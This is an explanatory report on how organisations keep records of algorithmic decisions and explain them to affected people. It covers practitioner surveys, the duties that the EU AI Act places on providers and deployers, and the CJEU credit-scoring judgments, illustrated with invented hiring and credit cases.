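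All of these figures are what people reported about their own workplaces. Chappidi and colleagues did not inspect any records, so the survey does not measure how good the records were. For example, 16% of respondents said that their organisation had found faults such as missing details, irrelevant material or systems that could not be reconciled, but an organisation that never looked for faults would have had none to report. Similarly, only 15% thought that their organisation failed to record something it should, but respondents could not report gaps they were unaware of (unwitting opacity).

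The figure for evasion, 23 out of 100, probably misses some cases, since people who evade rules try not to attract attention. It also doesn't distinguish a single incident from a daily habit. The respondents were paid volunteers from one panel, mostly early in their careers, and some may not have known what their legal department was doing. Even from a random sample, the same result would be compatible with a true share of about 16% to 32%.

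### From performance records to explanations

Outsiders such as clients and regulators had queried or challenged the records of 11% of the organisations. Chappidi and colleagues expect organisations to meet new legal requirements by extending systems they set up for internal purposes. At least 19% had already added record-keeping to an algorithmic system after putting it into use.

Records made for improving performance can be a poor basis for explaining a decision. Suppose the software firm that supplied Alice's bank keeps logs of response times, crashes and average error rates, but deletes individual inputs after a week to save space. Those logs give its engineers what they need to improve the system. If Alice complains three months later, the firm can show that the model was working normally on the day of the decision, but nobody can show her which income figure it used.

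Chappidi and colleagues cite a similar example from policing, a face recognition system that the English Court of Appeal considered in a 2020 case against South Wales Police. The system deleted images of people it did not recognise. This sensibly protected the privacy of passers-by, but it also made it harder to assess whether the system was fair.

Keeping everything is a poor solution too, because data protection law generally allows an organisation to keep personal data only for specific purposes, and only as much and for as long as those purposes require. One respondent wrongly thought that the GDPR and other rules required "endless retention of business activity records". Only 18% of respondents agreed that possible re-use of the data was a concern, although using a debugging log as evidence in a complaint is re-use.

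### Earlier evidence from Mozilla

An earlier, smaller Mozilla study, *AI Transparency in Practice* (Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky, 2023), drew on 52 survey respondents and seven interviewees. The researchers approached most of them because they worked on making AI transparent. The respondents' main motives for this work were to debug models and make them more accurate. They cited legal compliance and audits least.

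Most of what respondents produced went to clients, colleagues and managers. When Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky asked what respondents gave to the people affected by a decision, the only answer was that such people generally cannot debug a system. None of the 26 respondents to that part of the survey described giving anything to regulators or watchdogs, and nobody was working on information for the general public.

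If specialists in transparency had so little to offer outsiders, ordinary developers presumably had less. But only 19 of the 52 respondents finished the survey, and a blank answer could mean that the respondent was tired or that another department dealt with regulators. The 31% in the later survey also does not show that legal motives have grown since 2023, because Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky asked why people worked on transparency, while Chappidi and colleagues asked why organisations kept records. In both studies, internal uses came first.

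Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky also asked about tools that produce model explanations. Of the 19 people who answered, none fully trusted the results and 63% distrusted them outright. A deployer may be giving affected people explanations that the developer doesn't believe.

Outside pressure matters to some firms. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, cites German practitioners who described formal requirements for explaining models, shaped partly by regulation and by what clients wanted.

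### Who writes for outsiders

The people who know a system best may have little interest in describing it to outsiders. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, studied a startup with about ten people in development and related roles, where Jarvers was the AI governance officer. In November 2025, eight of its developers and product staff spent 90 minutes discussing 14 requirements the researchers had drawn from the EU AI Act, and ranked the resulting plans by impact and effort.

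The staff welcomed logging because they already wanted to trace errors that customers reported. They rated technical documentation as low impact and high effort, and judged its value beyond compliance "negligible". Final responsibility for compliance stayed with the governance officer. This was one small company whose products did not count as high-risk under the Act, and the staff were talking to a colleague whose job was compliance. Still, the case suggests how a firm could end up with good logs but little explanation of why it built the system as it did.

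At other firms, the person dealing with outsiders may work in sales. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 forms that vendors had completed for the GovAI Coalition, a group of American public bodies. They also interviewed ten people from public agencies and nine from vendors, including two chief executives, a marketing lead and a consultant. The form, a version of the FactSheet, asks 23 open questions about an AI product. The coalition keeps a public registry of completed forms, and some vendors saw the form as a way to advertise, including one who wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it.

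Kuehnert and colleagues read the documents themselves, so they could check what practitioners' own reports cannot establish. Vendors were best at describing what their product was for. But 21 of the 39 forms contained no performance results, and 18 of those 21 mentioned a measure of performance without giving a number. A public buyer cannot tell from such a form whether the vendor is hiding a bad result or never ran the test.

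Documents written by experts may also fail to meet their readers' needs. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 94 builders, 250 end-users and 56 policymakers about generative AI. Among builders, 76% knew of model cards, compared with 32% of end-users. While 53% of builders said that current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, only 28% of end-users agreed. People such as Alice, who do not operate the tools themselves, may be in a worse position than these end-users, who do.

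A bank employee may have to explain a loan refusal without having made the decision or having any record of the reasons. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers, including five in finance whose customers applied for loans through an automated system. They call these five "explainers-of-record". One banker said that customers were "not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me". A loan officer had seen the system approve one client and refuse the client's friend, who was in a very similar situation, and could only apologise. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed medical bills or natural disasters, but had little means of adding that context to the case.

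Five people are too few to show how common this is. They wanted only to know which factors had led to a refusal and what the customer could change, so that they could pass this on. The loan officer said he had "no" or "refer with caution" to work with.

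## The EU AI Act: who must keep the logs and who must give the explanation

The American loan officer could not explain a refusal because he had been told only "no", without the reasons. The EU's AI Act of 2024 tries to prevent this. For certain systems, it requires the supplier to build in logs and write instructions, and it requires the organisation that uses the system to explain its decisions. The organisation therefore depends on its supplier for the information it needs to explain them.

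Apart from some bans, the Act's strictest rules concern *high-risk* systems. Some are parts of products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. Others have a purpose listed in Annex III, which covers areas including education, recruitment, public benefits, credit scoring, policing and border control. A provider can exempt a listed system by documenting why it poses no significant risk, unless the system profiles people.

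A hypothetical hiring decision shows how the duties fit together. In March 2028, Marta applies to a freight company for a job as a warehouse manager. The company ranks applications with a system from a software firm, which built it on an AI laboratory's general-purpose language model and first sold it in January 2028. Marta has nine years' experience, but she set out her work history in a table and the model skipped most of it, so the system credits her with two years and scores her application 41 out of 100. The recruiter reads only applications that score 60 or more, so he rejects hers unread.

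The Act calls the software firm the *provider* and the freight company the *deployer*. It expects information to pass between the parties as follows.

| From | To | What has to pass between them | Where in the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI laboratory | Software firm | Documentation of the model's abilities, limits and technical requirements | Article 53, Annex XII |
| Other suppliers | Software firm | The information and access that a written agreement specifies | Article 25 |
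| Software firm | Freight company | A system that keeps logs and that people can oversee, with instructions | Articles 12, 13 and 14 |
| Freight company | Recruiter | Training, authority and support | Article 26 |
| Freight company | Marta | Notice that it uses the system, and an explanation if she asks | Articles 26 and 86 |

### What goes into the log

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists three purposes to which the recorded events must be relevant: identifying situations in which the system may become dangerous or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor the system after selling it, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. Explaining a decision to the affected person is not one of these purposes.

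The software firm could plausibly meet these requirements with a log of Marta's file number, her score, the time and the version of the system. That log would show a system working normally. The figure that mattered, two years of experience, was an intermediate result that the firm had no obvious reason to keep. If the log included that figure, anyone who compared it with the CV would quickly see the mistake.

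Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Those logs must include when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. For other systems, appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act does not specify which data to record. It suggests tools that track which inputs cause unwanted behaviour and whether the data drift over time. These could help the software firm discover that CVs with tables score badly, but they would not necessarily record what happened to Marta's CV.

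Technical standards are supposed to fill this gap. If the Commission cites a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow the standard are presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers. In 2025, the international bodies ISO and IEC circulated a draft standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which the European standards bodies planned to adopt. An ISO standard creates this presumption only after it has gone through the European procedure. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act, still cited the late arrival of standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

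### From the software firm to the recruiter

Article 13 requires the software firm to write instructions that let the freight company interpret the system's output. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks and, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system while it runs. These people should be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too readily, override its output and stop it.

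The freight company's duties mirror these. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This resembles the condition Adensamer and colleagues set for holding employees responsible. But the recruiter can watch for CVs with tables only if the software firm included them in the instructions, which it will have done only if somebody there tested such CVs or heard a complaint. He also cannot override the scores of applications that his employer's cut-off keeps him from opening.

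An outside overseer may struggle to tell whether any oversight took place. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that teams tend to point to an organisational chart as evidence. Better evidence would be the reviewer's name, the decisions that person is allowed to make, what triggers an intervention, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

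Both companies must keep logs for at least six months, but only logs "under their control". Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* includes this condition in its list of provider duties, and Article 26 sets the same condition for deployers. If the system runs on the software firm's servers, the firm probably controls the logs. Article 19 obliges it to keep them, but not to send the freight company the entry about Marta. The freight company would need a contract giving it access to the logs, much like the Australian agency that could not explain its rent subsidies.

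Six months is a minimum, and the proper period depends on the system's purpose. For recruitment it should arguably be much longer, because in France, for example, a person has five years from discovering discrimination at work to sue for compensation. But under data protection law, the freight company needs a reason to keep the CVs of people it did not hire. IAPP adds that most medium-sized companies have a policy on how long to keep records, but often cannot prove that the policy covers a particular AI system or that anybody knows how to retrieve the logs.

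Deployers also have to report risks. If the freight company has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when people follow the instructions, it must tell the supplier and the authorities and stop using the system. But deployers can report only the faults they notice, and a recruiter who reads only the high-scoring applications won't notice good ones that the system scored low.

### What Marta can find out

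Article 26 obliges the freight company to tell Marta that it uses the system on her application. She can then rely on Article 86. The version on the European Commission's *Article 86* page gives her a right to an explanation if she meets four conditions:

- The system appears in Annex III, and its listed purpose is not critical infrastructure.
- The deployer based its decision on the system's output.
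- The decision has legal effects on her or affects her about as seriously.
- She considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

Marta seems to qualify. The last condition depends on what she considers harmful, so she presumably does not have to prove discrimination before asking for an explanation. It also doesn't matter that a recruiter made the final decision, provided he relied on the score. The Article applies only where no other EU law, such as the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, already gives her the same right.

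Under Article 86, she can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This is a limited process explanation. The article does not entitle her to the log, the instructions, the training data, the system's error rate or the name of the supplier, and it sets no deadline for the answer. Any right to have the mistake corrected, or to have another person look at her application, has to come from another law.

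The freight company might reply that software ranked 212 applications by how well they matched the advertisement, that a recruiter considered the top 40, and that relevant experience mattered most. This is true and arguably covers both the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But Marta would conclude that other applicants had more experience. If the letter added that the software had counted two years of experience in her CV, she would see the error at once.

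The wording does not settle whether the company must include that figure. The best argument that it must rests on the word "meaningful", because an explanation that hides a mistake about her is of little use to her. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions. *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), a guide for companies from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), says the right is often needed to claim compensation or go to court. Judges do not have to follow either document. A more sceptical article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the right may have limited practical effect because it covers only certain high-risk systems and overlaps with the GDPR.

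Enforcement is uneven too. Under the Act, a company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaching the deployer's duties in Article 26, but this fine does not cover the duty to explain in Article 86. Each member state must set penalties for other breaches, so the freight company's risk depends on where it operates. The European Parliament and Council allowed the Commission's AI Office to fine breaches of any applicable provision for the systems it supervises, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. An AI laboratory that used its own product to hire staff could therefore face an EU fine for refusing to explain a rejection.

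Public bodies can see more than Marta can. An equality body that needs the software firm's technical documentation for its work can request it from the market surveillance authority, the national regulator responsible for the Act. The authority can demand the documentation from either company. If Marta complained to an equality body, its staff could check whether the firm had ever tested its software on CVs that contain tables.

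### Changing a system, or building on someone else's model

Suppose the freight company had asked a general-purpose chatbot to rank the CVs instead of buying a recruitment system. Article 25 would treat the company as the provider of a high-risk system, because it gave the chatbot a high-risk purpose. The company would have to arrange the logging, write the documentation and test the system, even though it had not built the chatbot. A company also becomes a provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or sells one under its own name.

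The chatbot's maker would have to help the freight company. The Omnibus specifies that a new provider should receive, where relevant, technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and technical access for testing. It also made breaches of this duty subject to fines. But the duty does not apply if the original maker clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of use may be enough. The freight company would then still be the provider, but the maker would not have to help it.

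Article 25 also governs the parts that go into a high-risk system. The software firm and each supplier of a model, tool or service must specify in writing what information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers that offer free, open-source components to the public are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The Act leaves the details to the two parties, and a small software firm may have to accept whatever a large supplier offers.

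Article 53 separately requires the laboratory to give firms that build on its model, or intend to, enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture and release date, the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data. The list does not include evaluation results, which the laboratory must document for the AI Office and national authorities to see on request. These duties are subject to protection for trade secrets, and makers of most open-source models are exempt from them.

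Suppose the laboratory updated its model in February 2028, and the new version read tables less well than the old one. Article 53 requires the laboratory to keep its documentation up to date, and a firm building on the model would want to know about this limitation. But the laboratory may not have noticed it. The software firm may have logged only the version of its own system, which had not changed. Nobody could then tell from the log which version of the model had read Marta's CV.

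### What each party can see of the supply chain

Marta knows that she applied to the freight company, and the freight company knows that it bought software from the software firm. The freight company may not know that the laboratory exists, because Article 13 does not expressly require the instructions to name the underlying model. *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term *accountability horizon* for the point beyond which a party cannot see who else is involved.

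The Act gives regulators more access than deployers to information about how an AI system was built. The software firm's technical documentation must describe any third-party pre-trained systems the firm used. An authority can read that documentation, but the freight company has no right to a copy. The freight company can ask the software firm about Marta's CV, and the software firm can ask the laboratory, but if the software firm doesn't ask, the freight company has nobody else to ask.

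Public information fills few of these gaps. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started with 36 large makers of AI models and ran automated searches for news articles, press releases and company blogs about their dealings. They then used a language model to extract relationships between organisations from more than 13,000 documents. The resulting map contains about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 excluding those that rarely appear. Regulators could use it to find suppliers that many companies depend on, where one failure could affect them all.

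It would probably not help the freight company. Cen and colleagues warn that public documents omit private deals and cover the large model makers best. A small software firm that pays for access to a model on standard terms has no reason to announce the deal. They also found that the supply chain is a network, in which an organisation can both supply another and depend on it. If the software firm sent CVs back to the laboratory for training, the freight company's applicants would also be a source of the model's data. The freight company would then need to know what had happened to their CVs as well as where the model came from.

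Better disclosure between companies would not solve everything either. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026; part-funded by Microsoft) gives three reasons why organisations using AI may be unaware of its risks. Suppliers may keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. They may not know that they have created a risk. Or the risk may come from a combination of components and appear only when somebody uses the finished system. Marta's case could be of this last kind if the software firm's program had converted her PDF to plain text in a way that caused an error only with the laboratory's new model. Both companies could then hand over perfect documentation of their own parts without explaining the error.

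Reed and colleagues focus mostly on *agentic* AI, meaning systems that pursue a goal set by a person but choose the steps themselves. Such a system can use outside tools or other AI systems. An agent that screens applicants might send one applicant's certificate to a translation service and list of former employers to a search tool, then choose different tools for the next applicant. The software firm could not have listed these tools in its instructions because it did not know which ones the agent would choose. A log would then have to contain every tool and system the agent used for each applicant, or nobody could find out later who contributed to the decision.

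Asking the agent afterwards is a poor substitute because a language model can produce a plausible account of its reasoning that has "no necessary connection with the truth", as Reed and colleagues put it. If the freight company pasted such an account into its letter to Marta, the letter might be clear but still not explain the decision.

### A right that may apply before the duties behind it

The duties on Annex III systems and the right to an explanation were originally due to start together on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI gave them different start dates. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the original start date. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the Omnibus also gave AI in regulated products another year.

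| Duty | Starting date |
|---|---|
| Makers of general-purpose models document them for other firms (Article 53) | 2 August 2025 |
| Deployers explain individual decisions (Article 86) | 2 August 2026, going by the wording |
| Logging, instructions, oversight, notice to affected people and supplier agreements, for Annex III systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Most of the same duties, for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
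| Compliance of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The amended text does not change the date on which Article 86 starts to apply. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* reproduces the general starting date of 2 August 2026 and the exceptions to it. The exception for high-risk systems covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, whereas Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The Commission's version of the Act marks every passage that the Omnibus changed, and none is in Article 86. Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) told Austrian consumers to expect the right to an explanation on 2 August 2026, and the right appears to have applied from that date.

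People may not yet be able to use the right to an explanation in Article 86. It covers high-risk systems, but the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are in Section 1, which does not apply until December 2027. A court could still apply Article 86 by reading Annex III as a plain list, which includes recruitment systems whether or not Section 1 applies.

Article 111 covers high-risk systems that were on the market before the new starting date of December 2027. Apart from the bans, the Act applies to the companies that supply or use these systems only if the design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this exempts deployers of every recruitment system in use in October 2026 from Article 86 for now, and they stay exempt after December 2027 unless the design changes significantly. Older systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.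 The literal reading seems more natural, though it leaves the August 2026 date with almost no effect, and the Omnibus doesn't explain why the legislators would have wanted that. The law firm Reed Smith's overview of the rules that started that day, *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026), does not mention Article 86.

If a court nevertheless held that the right already applies, deployers would owe explanations before anyone had a duty to keep the records needed to give them. In 2026 the Act does not yet oblige a software firm to build in logs, or a deployer to keep them or to train its overseers. The duty to tell applicants about the system has not started either, so most of them would not know to ask for an explanation. A deployer could still describe its own procedure, including the cut-off score, but it could explain what the system did with a particular CV only if somebody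 had kept that information for another reason. Few of the organisations surveyed by Chappidi and colleagues kept such information about people other than users.

The exemption for older systems could last a long time. Under the Omnibus, a company that has lawfully sold a single unit of a system before the starting date can keep selling the same type without additional obligations, as long as the design stays the same. If the software firm had sold its first copy in November 2027 rather than January 2028, Marta might have had no right under Article 86. Lawyers will argue about whether an update like the laboratory's in February counts as a significant change in the design, and answering that would require a record of what changed.

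### Should the deployer have to explain?

There is a good case for placing the duty to explain on the deployer. The freight company decided to rank applicants by software, set the cut-off at 60 and told its recruiter to ignore everyone below it. Neither the software firm nor the laboratory could explain those choices. The software firm's explanation of the model would show how the system arrived at 41 points, but not that nobody read the CV. Marta also knows how to contact the freight company, and she would otherwise have to send details of her working life to companies she has never heard of.

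The duty might also lead deployers to push for usable logs before they sign a contract, if they expect to answer for their decisions. This is plausible for a large bank but less so for a freight company that buys a standard product. Kuehnert and colleagues found that even public agencies often fail to get basic facts from suppliers.

The main objection is that the deployer may not know the answer. Reed and colleagues argue that placing the whole burden on one party makes it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. The arrangement also gives software firms little reason to improve their logs, because when a firm records almost nothing, its customers are the ones who must admit they can't explain a decision. The deployer may also have little reason to want detailed logs, since without them it can truthfully say that it doesn't know how the system reached a particular score.

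Reed and colleagues would keep the organisation that uses the system primarily responsible, but take account of what its suppliers contributed, knew and could have prevented. For explanations, this could mean that Marta still writes to the freight company, which has a right to get her log entry, the model version and any known faults from the software firm within a few weeks. The Act doesn't go that far. Oddly, it can offer more help to a company that turns a chatbot into a recruitment tool. That company becomes a new provider and can demand documentation, information about known failures and technical access from the chatbot's maker, unless the maker ruled out such uses. A deployer that buys a system designed for recruitment and uses it as intended gets the instructions for use instead.

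## Credit scoring: explaining a refusal when one firm computes the score and another acts on it

Under the AI Act, the deployer has to explain a decision even if only the system's supplier knows how it reached the result. Data protection law can oblige the supplier to explain too. The Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law for national courts, established this in two credit scoring cases. In both, a scoring firm calculated a score from a person's data, and another company relied on it to refuse that person as a customer.

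The cases depend on two articles of the GDPR. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

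Article 15 lets people ask an organisation what data it holds about them. If an automated decision falls under Article 22, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must answer these requests. A scoring firm and its client can both be controllers, each for its own use of the data.

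### CK's phone contract

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK because an automated assessment rated her as not creditworthy enough. The scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had carried out the assessment.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic behind her score. D&B challenged the order in the federal administrative court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more than it already had. In October 2019 the court ruled against D&B. The firm had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the court found that this did not enable her to understand how the firm had arrived at her score.

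That ruling was final, but CK still had to ask the City of Vienna to enforce it. The city's enforcement department refused on 13 January 2020, according to Vienna's administrative court (Verwaltungsgericht Wien, 2022). The city considered that D&B had done enough, although D&B had sent her nothing new since the ruling. CK challenged the refusal in the administrative court, which then had to decide exactly what D&B should hand over.

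The Vienna court appointed an expert, who drew up a list:

- the personal data that D&B had used, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that D&B had given CK for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data received the same value;
- the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the rest.

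There was good reason to check, because the information D&B had given CK showed her credit standing as very good, while the profile behind the refusal rated her unable to pay €10 a month. In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much an explanation must contain, whether the affected person must be able to verify it, and what should happen if it included trade secrets. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht, Austria's federal administrative court, paused at least one other data protection complaint until the Court of Justice answered.

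### When the score is itself the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union first had to settle whether a scoring firm makes a decision at all. It suspended CK's case until it had answered that question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. That case concerned a woman in Germany who was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but it refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

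Article 22 applies only to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court of Justice read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating how likely somebody is to repay. Everybody accepted that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. On the effects, the German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. Producing a score is therefore itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it.

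The Court considered whether SCHUFA's calculation was automated and how heavily banks rely on it, rather than who at the bank issues the refusal. It therefore seems that a bank cannot take the score outside Article 22 by having an employee sign the refusal.

The Court was worried that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, both companies could comply with the law without anybody explaining the score to the applicant. She could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. She could ask the lender if its decision was automated, but the lender generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

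The judgment also means that if producing the score is an automated decision, the GDPR prohibits it unless an exception applies. The German court seriously doubted that German law provided one, because the relevant provision regulates how companies use scores, not how agencies produce them.

One difficulty is that whether a score counts as a decision depends on the recipient's conduct, which the scoring firm may not know much about. Suppose a firm sends the same score to a phone company that rejects everyone below a cut-off and to a landlord who reads it alongside references and payslips. The score is probably an automated decision in the phone company's case and probably not in the landlord's. (Some people in the second position may be able to use Article 86 of the AI Act instead.)

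### What the scoring firm has to explain

In CK's case, the Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that she can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce her credit profile. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. The Court reasoned that people cannot effectively comment on or contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

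The words "actually applied" rule out a general description of credit scoring, as well as an accurate description of some other calculation. If D&B had sent the phone company a different profile from the one it described to CK, it would have to explain how it arrived at the profile it sent.

The Court also ruled that a firm cannot just send a complex mathematical formula or describe every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The firm cannot excuse itself by saying that its calculations are too complicated to explain. The affected person must be able to understand which of her data the firm used. The Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which researchers call a *counterfactual explanation*.

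The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list, and left the Vienna court to decide what would be enough for CK. It also treated checking the data as separate from understanding the logic. CK's right to check whether D&B's facts about her were correct comes from the general part of Article 15, which applies to both automated and human decisions.

The explanation the Court requires is mostly about the model, and includes the person's own data. It covers how D&B got from CK's data to her profile, but not obviously why the phone company wanted a credit check for a €10 contract or who chose the cut-off.

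### A worked score

An invented score shows what the different kinds of explanation are good for. The scoring firm starts everyone at 500 points, adds 20 for each year of payment history and subtracts 60 for each late payment:

score = 500 + (20 × years of history) − (60 × late payments)

The phone company accepts applicants who score 560 or more. Petra has four years of history and one late payment, so she scores 500 + 80 − 60 = 520, and the company refuses her.

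She is 40 points short. Without the late payment, she would have scored 580. With the late payment and six years of history, she would have scored exactly 560. Five years would have given her 540, which is not enough. These are the smallest changes to either factor that would have got her the contract.

| Explanation | What Petra learns | What the phone company learns | What a court learns |
|---|---|---|---|
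| The formula alone | How the firm scores people in general, but not what it recorded about her | How the score works, but not why Petra got 520 | The rule the firm claims to use, which it cannot yet test |
| The formula with her data | That the firm counted four years and one late payment | Why she was 40 points short | Whether the rule and the data really produce 520 |
| The two changes | That the late payment made the difference, and that two more years would also have done | What to tell her when she calls | What mattered to the outcome, but not whether the firm calculated it correctly |

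Petra could probably follow this formula. The Court objected to complex formulas, so a firm with a rule this short might well satisfy Article 15(1)(h) by sending her the rule along with her data. If the formula had 80 factors, some of which mattered only in combination, the two changes would help her much more than the formula would.

As in Daniel's housing-benefit case, she could not tell from them whether the data were wrong. If the late payment was for an electricity bill at a flat she had already moved out of, she would need to see the creditor and the date to realise that the bill wasn't hers.

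There is also a question of who can work out the two changes. The scoring firm knows the weights but may not know the pass mark, because the phone company chose it. It can tell Petra that she would have scored 580 without the late payment, but not that 580 would have been enough. The phone company knows that she was 40 points short but has no idea where she could have found them. To write the following letter, one of them needs information from the other:

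> We refused your application because your credit score was 520 and we ask for at least 560. The scoring firm counted four years of payment history and one late payment, an electricity bill of €38 from March 2025. Without that late payment you would have scored 580 and we would have accepted you. If the bill was not yours, or you paid it on time, please tell us and a member of staff will look at your application again.

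A court needs more than this letter, because the letter could be wrong. Suppose the firm told Petra that she had 580 points but sent the phone company 520. The formula and arithmetic in her letter might look fine, and only the firm's record of what it sent would reveal the discrepancy. CK complained of roughly this kind of problem. A court could also use other people's scores, the last item on the expert's list, to check whether the letter left out a factor. If somebody else with four years of history and one late payment scored 560, the firm must have used a factor that it hadn't mentioned.

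### Trade secrets

Scoring firms have some reason to worry that explanations of this kind will reveal their formulas. If Petra learns that she would have scored 580 without the late payment, she knows that a late payment lowers a score by 60 points. If she also learns that two more years would have brought her to 560, she can work out that each year adds 20 points and that everyone starts at 500, which gives her the whole formula.

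The firm could reveal less by leaving out the alternative scores and telling Petra only that she would have passed in either case. She would then know that the late payment lowered her score by at least 40 points, but not the exact number. If the formula is long, one applicant's letter would reveal very little of it. So secrecy and explanation do conflict, but often less than a firm's lawyers might suggest.

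The Court of Justice requires a firm that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, or personal data about other people, to give the information to a data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the competing interests and decides whether the affected person may see all of the information or only part of it. Under the GDPR, concern for trade secrets should not lead a firm to withhold everything.

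Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would endanger a trade secret. The Court held that EU law does not allow such a rule, because a state cannot decide in advance how the right of access weighs against trade secrets.

This arrangement lets a court compare CK's score with other people's without showing her their data, but she has to trust somebody else's check. The checker also needs the right skills, and the Vienna court had to bring in an expert. Most people will presumably never have their score checked this way, since an authority is likely to see the firm's file only after the firm has refused and the person has complained.

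### Austria after the judgment

In a circular of 11 March, less than two weeks after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), told the trade body for credit agencies to expect a high standard. General descriptions of scoring would probably not be enough, and an answer had to address the individual's own case. Firms that relied on trade secrets would have to show them to the authority, and those that failed to answer properly could be fined.

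In September, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) decided a case in which two companies had each left it to somebody else to explain a refusal. In October 2023, a man applied online to the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft through a switching service. Within a single minute, he received one email welcoming him as a customer and another rejecting him because of his credit rating. The rejection email told him to direct any questions to the credit agency KSV1870.

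KSV1870 argued that it only supplied information and had no say in whom the supplier accepted. It had told the man which variables could affect his score, but regarded the method of calculation as a trade secret. The supplier told him it had refused him because of KSV1870's score, and otherwise referred him to KSV1870's information. He said his score was 403, on a scale where higher numbers mean greater risk, and a letter from the supplier suggested that the company automatically refused anyone at 400 or above. When he objected, KSV1870 reviewed the score by hand and improved it. By the time the supplier offered him a contract on different terms, he had signed a more expensive one elsewhere.

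The two emails turned out to be useful evidence. The authority concluded that nobody could have checked the application, looked up the score, made a decision and written a message in one minute, so the process must have been automatic. (The supplier admitted this.)

The authority nevertheless accepted that the supplier needed an automated check before entering into contracts. The supplier received at least 6,000 applications a month, and checking them by hand for half an hour each would take 3,000 hours, or about 18 full-time employees. KSV1870 could not use the same exception because it had no contract with the man and wasn't going to have one. The authority prohibited it from calculating scores about him for automated decisions unless he consents. The supplier may therefore lawfully automate a decision that depends on a score KSV1870 may not lawfully produce without his consent.

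Within four weeks, both companies had to explain which of the man's data went into the score, what mathematical and statistical principles were used to calculate it, how much each item mattered and whether it raised or lowered the score, and what the score could mean for a contract. An average person had to be able to understand the explanation. The supplier probably needs KSV1870's help to comply.

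datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that in 2025 the Hamburg authority also applied the SCHUFA judgment to the financial sector.

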